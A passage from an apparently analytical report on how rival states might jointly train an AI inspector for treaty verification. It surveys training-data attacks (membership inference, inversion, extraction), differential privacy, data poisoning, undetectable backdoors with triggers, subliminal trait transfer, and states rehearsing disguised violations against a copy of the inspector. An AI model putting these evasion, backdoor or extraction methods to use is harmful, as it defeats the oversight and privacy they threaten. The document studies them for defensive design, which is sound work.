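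The chip manufacturers do not claim to protect against this kind of physical attack. Cloud customers may accept the risk because the cloud company has guards and a reputation to lose. But if the enclave is in A's territory, B must assume that A's engineers can spend as long as they like alone with the machine. They could read B's fifty records, or use a stolen key to pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one and have B send its data there. Moving the machine to B's territory would just expose A to the same attacks.

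Both attacks require physical access to the hardware, so A and B could still use an enclave if they could stop each other from getting that access.

### A computer that both sides guard

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that rival states jointly build and guard a data centre, preferably in a neutral country. Both sides would inspect the equipment before installation and watch it afterwards, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. The main purpose would be to check confidential evidence, but Harack and colleagues suggest that states could also develop AI there. Rivals could then use the data centre to train a shared inspector, which would be a fairly modest use of it.

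They also suggest using a key from each side to encrypt everything that leaves the building. A and B could store the inspector this way between inspections, so that neither could open the file alone and search the weights for traces of the other's records.

Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they acknowledge security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. For example, cutting the building off from outside networks would make data harder to steal, but the two governments would still want to check from outside that nobody was tampering with the equipment. Any camera feed or alarm they used for this could also leak secrets.

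Each side might also insist on being able to wipe or destroy the computers on its own if somebody attacked the building. This would protect A's records, but it would also let A destroy the only copy of the inspector shortly before an inspection it expected to fail. The states would therefore need a backup somewhere else.

Guards can't protect against a flaw that the manufacturer built into the chip. Cankaya's sealed evaluation environment therefore uses at least three separate machines, with hardware and software from different sources. The inspected state trusts one of them, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts another. Each machine receives the same data and does the same calculation, and nothing leaves the environment unless all the results match. To release a false result, an attacker would have to corrupt every machine in the same way.

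Cankaya designed this environment to check records of AI computing, but training a model in it would be harder. His design works best when the output is very short, such as "no violation", because a machine then has no room to hide a secret in its answer. A trained model may contain millions of weights, and different chips often round numbers slightly differently. If the states accepted differences in the last binary digit of each weight to allow for this, a corrupt machine could hide a million bits of A's data in a million-weight model.

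The three machines would therefore have to produce exactly the same weights. Cankaya argues that they can reproduce each other's rounding if the operator records details such as the type of chip, the software and the number of items processed together. But he demonstrated this only for running a finished model, so A and B would have to show that it also works throughout training. Or they could keep the trained inspector inside the environment permanently and release only its verdicts.

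Even a blocked result can give B one bit of information. B's machine could deliberately give a wrong answer whenever a certain fact about A was true. The results would then not match, and B would see that nothing had come out. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on how many such failures can occur before the states investigate. He also lists a secure power supply among the unsolved problems, because power lines can carry hidden signals.

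Once the training was over, the states would have to erase the records. Cankaya describes checking this by filling a machine's memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen parts of it. If the machine can return them all quickly enough, it has no room left for anything else. He estimates the check would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives. The check would need to cover all three machines, including the one that B supplied.

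According to Cankaya, the whole environment could fit in as few as three racks of computers, which would make it much easier to guard than a full data centre. A and B could put it inside a building like the one Harack and colleagues propose. The guards would make physical attacks difficult, and the independent machines would offer some protection if one manufacturer had secretly helped its government. However, neither design has been built or tested by a hostile intelligence service.

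### Federated training in practice

The closest real example involves three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these laboratories trained language models together without moving their restricted data between sites. They first trained models of up to 70 billion weights on public research papers. They later moved the system to classified machines, including the El Capitan supercomputer, and trained models on private data held by all three.

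Only model weights travel between the laboratories. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that weights can leak data, and the laboratories manage this risk with other security controls and reviews before anything is released. Nobody has validated a way to measure how much leaks from models of this size in real use. The laboratories can accept that uncertainty because they all belong to the NNSA, which would bear the harm of any leak between them. If Los Alamos recovered a document from Sandia, it would be a security incident, but the US government would still have the document.

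A second project in the same report shows why rivals might want to combine their data. Four US supercomputing sites adapted a language model to chemistry, each using data for a different type of chemical task. The combined model did better than any model trained at a single site. A and B could see a similar benefit if their examples showed violations disguised in different ways.

Chemical companies have stronger reasons to keep secrets from each other. Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) tested federated training on data from three plants with different operating conditions in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization*. The shared model predicted the plants' behaviour better than models trained at each plant alone, and about as well as one trained on all the data in one place. They ran the experiment on existing data and note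 that working deployments in chemical plants remain rare. Their design relies on secure aggregation, so with only three plants, any two could work out the third's update by combining what they know.

Banks have a similar reason to cooperate against money laundering, because criminals move money through several banks and each bank can follow only part of the trail. Kotevska and colleagues describe federated learning in finance as mature, though some of the best-known work is still at the trial stage. In 2025 Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported on tests with thirteen banks that included federated training of a fraud detector. In the tests, which used ten million artificial transactions, the detector was twice as effective at catching known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data. Fraud and money laundering are different crimes, but banks look for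 both by searching for unusual payments.

The banks compete for customers, but they all want to catch criminals, and each answers to regulators who can fine it for misusing another bank's data. The chemical plants could use contracts and trade-secret law, and the laboratories have a common owner. These protections matter because federated learning makes it harder, but not impossible, to see other participants' data. A and B have no court or regulator above them. If B's engineers reconstructed A's records from the updates, they would probably be following their government's orders, and A could complain only to that government.

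## What secrets can be recovered from the finished model?

Even if A and B train the inspector without seeing each other's records, they still have to decide who keeps its weights. They could lock the weights in a sealed machine, but A is unlikely to let the inspector read records from its weapons laboratory before A's engineers have examined it. B could use a fingerprint to check that nobody had swapped the inspector, but will want a copy to test whether it catches anything. A state with its own copy can run any number of made-up records through the inspector, read the exact score for each and study the weights directly. A limit on answers, such as the 80 bits in Rowstron's protocol, therefore restricts only a state that has to question a sealed machine.

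Machine-learning researchers have developed three main ways to learn about training data from a finished model. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was used in training. Inversion reconstructs what a typical record looked like, and extraction makes a language model repeat its training text. The evidence comes from experiments with photographs and ordinary text, since no rival states are known to share a violation detector.

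### Membership inference

A model usually makes smaller errors on its training records than on similar new ones. An attacker who already has a candidate record can use this difference to guess whether the model was trained on it. In the strongest attacks, she trains many reference models, some with the candidate and some without it, and checks which group's errors on that record are closer to the real model's.

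To test this attack, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models on web text, the largest with a billion weights. The attack's score was the chance that it ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. When training passed through the text only once, as is common for large language models, the attack always scored below 0.7. In another test, training a model twice on half the text instead of once on all of it raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. A and B have so few records that they would have to train their inspector on each one many times, which would probably make it easier to attack.

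The number of examples also matters. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, took image classifiers that already recognised general pictures and adapted them to smaller collections. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the share of training records she recognises minus the share of other records she wrongly picks out. It fell roughly as

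advantage ∝ 1/√*n*

where *n* is the number of examples in each class. A hundred times as many examples would therefore cut the advantage to a tenth. The most exposed records became safer much more slowly. At the rate the researchers measured for them, the same reduction would take about 5,000 times as many examples.

B could use membership inference to confirm that a record it had stolen from A was genuine. But the attack is probably more useful to A, which has the originals of whatever B's spies recorded. A's five sensitive facilities produce 260 weekly records a year, and A could test them all to find which ones B had contributed. An attack set to give one false alarm in a thousand would miss many of B's records but produce few false leads, and one correctly identified week could be enough to expose a spy.

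The attack would also take little computing time. Tobaben and colleagues used 256 reference models, and if a small inspector trains in a minute, A could train 256 of them in little more than four hours. B's main protection is that its record may have come from a different meter and not quite match A's own.

Language models are harder to attack this way because even one reference model is expensive to train. But *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require training one and takes only two passes through a model per text. It focuses on words the model predicts wrongly, which reveal more about membership than those it predicts correctly.

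### Inversion

Inversion doesn't require a candidate record. The attacker starts with a random input and adjusts it until the model is as confident as possible that it belongs to a chosen class. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), early attacks adjusted the picture itself, while newer ones search only among the pictures that an image generator can produce. The generator can learn from public data. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), for instance, it learned from photographs of people outside the private collection. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) report that such attacks produce convincing pictures that closely resemble the private training data.

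A face-recognition model has a separate class for each person, so inversion can recover an individual face. A and B's inspector has only two classes, and inverting "violation" would give something like a blend of records from ten facilities. Most of this might be harmless, since both states already know what they have banned. But suppose the inspector has learned to treat unusually cool chips as a sign of a violation, because A's weapons laboratory has special cooling. The reconstructed record would show cool chips, and B could guess why. B could also use the joint simulator to keep its reconstructions realistic, just as attackers use an image generator to get realistic faces from face-recognition models.

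Protecting against inversion may conflict with making the inspector hard to fool. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks* compares how well classifiers resist inversion with how well they resist small malicious changes to their inputs, and its title refers to a trade-off between the two. *Reducing information dependency* attributes the privacy of training data to a model's reliance on features that such changes can exploit. If this also holds for chip measurements, A and B need an inspector that is hard to mislead with a disguise, but such an inspector would reveal more about its training data.

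Other attacks try to recover individual records instead of a typical one. Maciazek (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, trained a second neural network to reconstruct a classifier's training pictures from its weights. Earlier attacks assumed the attacker had all but one of the training pictures. Maciazek's attacker knows only what sort of data the developers used. The attack worked on three types of image classifier adapted using small collections of digits, objects or faces. A and B's situation is worryingly similar, since they have few examples and would probably adapt an existing model.

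### Extraction

An attacker can also give a language model the beginning of a passage and see whether it continues with the original text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this with 14 models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding test, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time.

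Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, had memorised a few almost completely. The researchers gave it the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel and recovered nearly the whole book.

Exact matching also misses some leaks. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts both exact copies and copies with up to five small edits. For one passage, its search found no chance of an exact copy but at least an 86% chance of a near copy. Larger models generally leaked more.

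An inspector built on a language model and trained on A's secret documents could recite passages from them, especially if the documents open with standard headings that B could guess and use as prompts. Giving that inspector written rules instead of training it on the documents would avoid this risk. An inspector that reads chip measurements and returns only a score can't recite anything, because it doesn't output text.

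They would also have to test for each kind of leak separately, because a detector that passed one test could still fail another. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could tell that a text was in the training data and how easily she could extract it.

### Rehearsing against a copy

A copy would be useful to A even if it revealed nothing about B's records. A could test its planned violations on the copy without B ever knowing, and drop any that were flagged. A would also know how the states had trained the inspector, and would control most of the records the inspector would see. These conditions are unusually good for cheating. A company that runs a fraud detector can learn from the criminals it catches, whereas A would attempt only violations that the copy had failed to flag.

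Cankaya accepts that a state could secretly test attacks on a replica of the verification system, but argues that a real attempt would still have to get past every layer of protection, every time. A disguise that fooled the inspector would not by itself get past the guards or the devices that record network traffic.

He also relies on random sampling. If 1% of the items are faulty, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, and if 0.1% are faulty, 3,000 checks give about the same chance. But these figures are for a perfect checker. If the inspector recognises only half of A's violations, the chance over 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. If A has rehearsed until the inspector recognises only one in a hundred, it falls to 3%, and if the disguise always works, extra checks don't help.

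Sampling is therefore much more useful for exact checks than for checks that require the inspector's judgement. For example, rehearsal can't make an unlisted model match the approved list.

A and B could instead keep the weights where neither can access them, perhaps in the jointly guarded building that Harack and colleagues propose. This would make rehearsal harder, but A could train an imitation on its own fifty records and the joint simulator, and practise on that. The states could also train several inspectors and choose one at random just before each inspection, so that A would have to fool all of them. If they all learned from the same hundred examples, though, they would probably share many weaknesses. Changing the examples should help more than retraining on the old ones. But every new version the states released would give its holders another chance to recover the training data.

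### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a record from the finished model, whatever attack they use. It doesn't prevent rehearsal, which depends only on how the inspector behaves. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. Imagine two data sets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *O* of possible finished models,

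Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + *δ*

and the same is true with *D* and *D*′ swapped. Here *ε* (epsilon) limits how much the extra record can change the probability of any outcome, and *δ* (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. If *ε* is 0.1, the record can multiply the probability by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A supplied a certain record. Leaving *δ* aside, the finished model could raise B's estimate to at most 52.5%.

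The usual training method adds noise to the gradients. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Choose a random batch of records.
2. Calculate the gradient *g* for each record separately.
3. Multiply *g* by the smaller of 1 and *C*/‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is its length. This is called clipping, and it ensures that no record's gradient is longer than *C*.
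4. Add up the clipped gradients and divide by the intended batch size, *n*.
5. Add random noise to the result for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σC*/*n*. The number *σ* is called the noise multiplier.
6. Use the noisy result to adjust the weights, and repeat.

Clipping limits how much any one record can influence a step, and the noise hides the remaining influence. Every step reveals a little more, so *ε* grows during training.

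Ordinary training without the noise might be private enough if A and B had enough examples. Tobaben and colleagues estimated how many examples per class this would take for the attack to succeed no more often than a guarantee of *ε* = 1 permits. They estimated about 19,000 for an attacker who accepts one false alarm in a thousand. Protecting the most exposed record would take about 7 million, even against an attacker who accepts one false alarm in ten.

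### Protecting a facility instead of a record

A guarantee for each record is not enough if the secret is a fact about a whole building. Suppose A supplies ten violation examples and thirty compliant examples from its third facility. All forty show the special cooling, so hiding any one of them does little to hide the cooling.

The formula shows how quickly the protection weakens. If each record has *ε* = 0.1, adding the first can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^0.1, adding the second can multiply it by e^0.1 again, and so on. For all forty records, the limit is

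(e^0.1)^40 = e^4 ≈ 55

So the facility has *ε* = 4. If B thought there was a 50% chance that the third facility had supplied any data, the model could raise B's estimate to 98%. The real leak might be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out this worst case. To give the whole facility *ε* = 0.1, the states would have to reduce *ε* for each record to 0.0025, which takes about forty times as much noise.

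Whoever chooses the unit can also make a weak guarantee look strong. If the unit were one of the 30-second windows that Rahman and Tajdari used, a small *ε* would guarantee almost no protection for a week of data, let alone for the building. A treaty should therefore name the facility as the protected unit.

### How much noise fifty examples need

Suppose A's fifty violation examples all go into a single training step, with a noise multiplier of 1 and an inspector that has 10,000 weights. Each weight receives noise of about *C*/*n*. The overall length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is about

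√10,000 × *C*/*n* = 100*C*/*n*

With fifty examples, the noise is 2*C*. The inspector is supposed to learn from the average of the clipped gradients, which can't be longer than *C*, so the noise is at least twice as large as the signal. If the states protect A's five facilities instead of individual examples, they combine each facility's gradients before clipping, so *n* falls to 5 and the noise rises to 20*C*. With 50,000 separately protected examples, it would be only 0.002*C*.

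Adding thirty compliant examples from each facility would give A two hundred records and reduce the first figure from 2*C* to 0.5*C*. The second figure would not change, because A would still have only five facilities. Including B's data would at best halve both figures.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem either. To keep the same total privacy over a hundred steps, each step would need ten times as much noise. Some of that noise cancels out, but the total is still a hundred times the original amount, while the signal can grow at most a hundredfold. The privacy in this example isn't very strong, since one step with a noise multiplier of 1 gives *ε* of about 4.4 when *δ* is one in 100,000.

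Comparing lengths is only a rough guide, since much of the noise may fall on weights that hardly affect the verdict. But experiments on images support the same conclusion. Maciazek found that noisy training could not stop his reconstruction attack on small data sets without severely damaging the classifier's accuracy. With enough data, however, differential privacy can block such attacks with little or no loss of accuracy. Tobaben and colleagues similarly write that differential privacy often has a negligible effect on accuracy when there are tens of thousands of examples per class and a good pretrained model.

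Differential privacy is weakest where violations are rare. It could protect a large collection of commercial records very well, but A's secrets are in the few records from its five sensitive facilities.

*VaultGemma* (2025) shows how much data the method needs. It describes a Google language model with a billion weights, which was, at its release, the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. The published settings imply noise of only about 0.04*C* per step, even though the model has 100,000 times as many weights as the inspector in the example.

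The guarantee is *ε* ≤ 2 for each sequence. The researchers tested the model on about a million samples from its training data and found no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some. The protection reduced the model's capability to about that of an ordinary model from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, while a similar-sized Gemma model without the protection scored 40%.

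VaultGemma's guarantee also has the same weakness as a guarantee for individual records. It treats each copy of a document separately, and some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, *ε* could be as high as 14, which allows a ratio of more than a million. The test suggests that VaultGemma leaks far less than this, but A would be relying on the test rather than the mathematical guarantee.

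### Public data, smaller models and artificial records

A and B could do most of the training on non-secret data, such as staged runs or records from commercial sites, and use the secret records only for a final adjustment. If this adjustment changed just 100 weights, the noise would be ten times shorter than if it changed 10,000. Its length would be 0.2*C* for A's fifty examples, which is tolerable, but still 2*C* for A's five facilities. The earlier training data would have no protection, so the states would have to be sure it contained no secrets. The VaultGemma team warns that calling a model private when only its last stage of training was private can create a false sense of security.

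Smaller models are also harder to attack. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) recommends larger training sets and smaller models, or even linear ones, which add up weighted measurements. It cautions that a smaller model may do worse on new data and that better attacks may defeat these defences. An inspector has to recognise unfamiliar disguises, so poor performance on new data would be a serious drawback.

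A could instead train a generator on its secret records and give B only the artificial records that the generator produces. But a language model is also a generator fitted to its training data, and Cooper and colleagues got one to reproduce almost a whole book. A generator fitted to fifty weekly records might likewise produce near copies of some of them. A could compare the output with the originals and delete both exact and near copies. The remaining records could still reveal the special cooling if every artificial chip ran at 40°C.

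If A trained the generator with differential privacy, B could study any number of artificial records without weakening the guarantee. But the generator would learn from the same fifty examples and five facilities, so it would need the same sort of noise. A generator usually has to learn more detail than a classifier, so its records might be too poor to train an inspector.

Ganesh and colleagues propose a less strict standard than differential privacy. It limits an attacker's chance of reconstructing each secret and allows weaker protection for less important ones. A might insist on strong protection for its cooling system but accept less for the number of chips. Ganesh and colleagues also limited how often each secret appeared in the training data, which let them use about one eighth of the noise and reduced the model's error by about 7.5%. However, their standard doesn't hide which records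 contain a secret, and someone must first identify all the secrets, which they consider perhaps the hardest part.

They designed it for a company that trains a model on its own data and wants the model to work well. They expect a data owner with no stake in the model's success to demand as much protection as possible. A has even more reason to demand protection, because stronger protection for its records would also make the inspector less likely to recognise A's own violations.

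## Can either side trust examples supplied by the other?

A and B each supply half of the violation examples, and each would gain from an inspector that misses its own violations. So each has to ask whether the other's records are genuine, and whether they could spoil the inspector without anyone noticing. The evidence on spoiled models comes from machine-learning research. Arms-control researchers face a similar problem with nuclear warheads, because an inspector may need a genuine warhead for comparison and only the inspected state can provide one. Nobody is known to have tested the possible safeguards on an inspector shared by rival states.

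### How a supplier can mislead

A can lie about a label by slipping a disguised training run in among its compliant examples, which teaches the inspector that the disguise is permitted work. Kimpson measured this effect on his detector for AI chips, which learns only what permitted work looks like. When ordinary training made up 7% of the recordings it learned from, the detector flagged no part of another run of the same kind. His hardest disguise typically escaped completely only when training made up 60% of the recordings. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspectors would have had no sign of a problem. Kimpson calls this a silent failure, as opposed to a loud one, in which permitted work sets off so many alarms that the recordings are obviously faulty.

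Genuine violations with correct labels can also mislead. A's fifty training runs might all use undisguised chips at full power, while the runs it plans to hide would use half the power and mix in other work. The inspector would then do badly at detecting the hidden runs, despite doing well on A's examples.

B might choose misleading examples for the opposite reason, to cause false alarms. If it staged training runs that closely resembled the lawful simulations in A's weapons laboratories, the inspector might flag those simulations. B could then demand access to the laboratories, or use the alarms as an excuse to leave the treaty.

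A backdoor is a more precise attack, in which a specific trigger makes the inspector report "no violation". The trigger could be a pattern of pauses that A can produce on its chips at will. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because nobody else would think to put that pattern in a test record.

The easiest way to cheat is to leave out examples. Suppose A knows twelve ways to disguise a training run and supplies examples of eleven. B would find nothing wrong with the collection, because every record is genuine and every label is correct. A needs no skill in machine learning to do this, and if B later catches A using the twelfth disguise, A can claim to have invented it after the collection closed. The omission could help A avoid detection, since Rahman and Tajdari's detector for AI chips missed more than half of the cases of one disguise that they had left out of its training.

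The treaty could require each state to declare every disguise it knows. A state that withheld one would then be making a false declaration, which a defector might expose, but B would still have no example of it to examine. The chemical inspectors' library had a similar gap before the Salisbury poisoning, although nobody has shown that any government left it on purpose.

### How little bad data is enough

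An experiment by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities suggests that A and B could not rely on a large amount of data from neutral companies to dilute any bad examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

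Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tried, while 100 were not. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers adapted existing models. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but the researchers could not say how long one would last.

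The figure of 250 does not apply directly to A and B, because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and chip measurements are not documents. But A would have plenty of material. Even if each covered only one chip, its fifty week-long records would contain about a million thirty-second windows, all chosen by A. A also wouldn't have to sneak its examples into somebody else's collection, as the attackers Souly and colleagues had in mind must, because it would be invited to supply them.

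### Can B find a backdoor?

In some cases B cannot find a backdoor even in principle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve loans. The company could secretly add a backdoor, so that a tiny change to any application would reverse the model's decision. They prove that the company could hide such a backdoor in any model using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the bank could only submit inputs and see the outputs, it could not find any input on which the model behaved differently from one without the backdoor.

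Their other main result is more worrying for A and B, who would want to study the inspector's weights. For two simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The cheat follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Both results, like modern cryptography, assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

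In these proofs, the cheat trains the model or controls its random numbers. A state that supplies only data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that existing methods would detect a backdoor planted through data alone. But A would have the greater power if the states used federated averaging, where each trains its own copy of the model, or if the inspector started from a language model that one of A's companies had trained.

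A and B can use a method called coin-flipping to generate the random numbers so that neither state controls them. Each state picks a secret number below 1,000 and publishes a commitment to it. After both commitments are public, the states reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last three digits. If A picked 412 and B picked 871, the sum is 1,283 and the result is 283. Neither state could steer the result because it had to commit to its own number before seeing the other's. A state that sees the other's number first could still refuse to reveal its own, so the treaty should treat a refusal as a failure to investigate rather than allow another try.

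*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives B some further reassurance about backdoors planted through labels. If a model can learn the secret rule for its trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The argument doesn't cover specially designed records or tampering with the weights.

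B would also need examples that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko expects defenders to find these by deliberately attacking the model or after an incident. B would have no incident to study until A used the backdoor, and might have none even then, because a successful backdoor would make the detector report "no violation".

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without looking for germs. Their method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gets 15% of questions wrong. To calculate 30 + 45, a user picks a random number, say 62, and asks three questions:

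- 30 + 62, which gives 92
- 45 − 62, which gives −17, or 83 when only two digits count
- 92 + 83, which gives 175, or 75

The program never receives the question 30 + 45, so a backdoor that corrupts only that answer has no effect. If the errors are random, all three answers are right at least 55% of the time (1 − 3 × 0.15). The user can therefore repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the majority answer.

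This works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results where the correct answers nearly follow a weighted sum, a polynomial or certain other simple rules. But nobody knows such a rule for telling a disguised training run from a weather simulation. If the states had one, they could write it into the treaty and would have little need to train an inspector. The proofs also assume that no attacker chose the correct answers, but here A labels half of the violation examples.

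### Traits hidden in generated examples

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass its traits, including harmful tendencies, to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they call subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers and trained a second model on the numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the second model then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though Cloud's team had filtered out references to the trait.

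As Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Owls*, the preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A and B could therefore reduce the risk by ensuring that the inspector shares no base model with the models that write its examples.

The effect also appeared in later experiments with reworded text. Gisler and colleagues told a model to love dolphins and had it faithfully reword sentences, including insults to dolphins. A copy trained on the reworded insults still chose dolphins about 18 percentage points more often than one trained on an ordinary model's rewording. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

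Dubiński and colleagues transferred part of a backdoor from one model to another using sequences of numbers. They trained the first model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write the sequences. The second model, trained on those sequences, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's. It learned from the first model's probabilities for each next number, which contain more information than the numbers alone. Another version used only the numbers, but took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

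Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on a popular shortcut, training a small add-on to the model. The effect disappeared when they changed all the model's weights instead, and it usually weakened when they tested the model with different opening instructions. However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a related attack that works regardless of which model writes the data and which learns from it. It survived eleven defences that filter or rewrite the data. If other researchers confirm this, avoiding a shared base model will not be enough protection.

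It is also hard to trace such a trait to the examples that caused it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried three methods and found that the same method could work well for a preference for dogs but poorly for one for elephants. A more reliable technique compares the data with what other models, each trained to prefer a different animal, would have written. B could build those comparison models only if it knew roughly what A was trying to hide.

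For A and B, the danger lies mainly in examples written by a language model, such as descriptions of forbidden projects. Sensor readings do not come from a language model, although A could generate readings and claim that it measured them. A small inspector for chip measurements, trained from random starting weights, would also share no base model with A's generator. For the inspector that reads documents, the states could follow Gisler and colleagues' suggestion to track where the data came from and test the model that wrote it.

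### Two suppliers have no majority

Some versions of federated learning ignore contributions that differ greatly from the rest. Suppose five participants propose changes of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 90 to one weight. The average is 22, but the median (the middle value) is 5, so using the median makes the extreme contribution almost harmless. This works only if most participants are honest, because if three of the five sent 90, the median would be 90.

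With only two participants, the median is the same as the average. If A sends 5 and B sends 90, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which one is wrong. A rule that always discards the larger number would punish an honest state whenever its number was larger. Any rule that treats the two states equally would give the same result whether the cheat sent the 5 or the 90.

Three honest neutral states could outvote A, but they would know far less about weapons laboratories. Their records would come from commercial data centres and resemble one another. A's honest records would show unusual equipment and special cooling, so the defence might treat them as outliers and discard the data the inspector most needs, yet it would accept a poisoned record that resembled the commercial ones.

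Hiding the data makes bad contributions harder to detect. With secure aggregation, the server in the first example receives only the total, 110, and cannot see that one participant sent 90. With encrypted training, B's engineers cannot check A's records for errors such as a weather simulation mislabelled as a violation. Bottoni and colleagues describe an earlier system, RoFL, in which participants prove that their hidden updates meet agreed conditions. The proofs need considerable computing power. They could show, for example, that A's number is below 10, but not that A calculated it from genuine records.

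Secrecy therefore mainly keeps B from catching crude lies. Reading the records would help less against a well-made backdoor, since Draganov and colleagues say their poison survives even if the defender knows exactly how the attacker planted it. Reading them also wouldn't expose an omission unless B already knew of a disguise that the records left out.

### The reference warhead

US-Russian nuclear arms control has relied mainly on counting missiles and other delivery vehicles, according to Yan and Glaser's *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015). A future treaty might limit the total number of warheads, including those in storage. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead, because otherwise a state could dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. They would have to do this without learning how the warhead works.

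An attribute check tests whether the object meets thresholds that both sides agreed on beforehand. Inspectors might check that it contains more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. They do not need a reference warhead, but a plain lump of plutonium might pass. Stricter thresholds would make the check harder to fool but would reveal more about the real design.

Radiation readings can be ambiguous because surrounding material absorbs radiation. A large mass behind thick shielding may look like a smaller one behind thin shielding. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) therefore examines how well different techniques characterise an object when inspectors do not fully know what is inside it.

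A template check compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead. The Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, has used such a system since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers. TRIS grew out of that system and needs only sixteen numbers for the comparison (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2020).

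A template is harder to imitate than a few thresholds, but Pantex can trust its references because one government owns them all. If a rival supplied a dummy as the reference and then presented more of the same dummies for inspection, they would all match. Inspectors might also want the host to show that a non-warhead object fails the test, since a rigged machine could report a match for anything. The two sides would need a procedure for handling a real warhead that failed the test.

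Both kinds of check need an information barrier, a device that takes in the secret measurement and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The host must be sure the device doesn't leak anything, and the inspectors must be sure the host hasn't rigged it. The barrier also prevents the inspectors from studying the reference's radiation in detail, which might have revealed that it was a dummy. B would have the same difficulty checking whether A's records were genuine if they were in a sealed machine.

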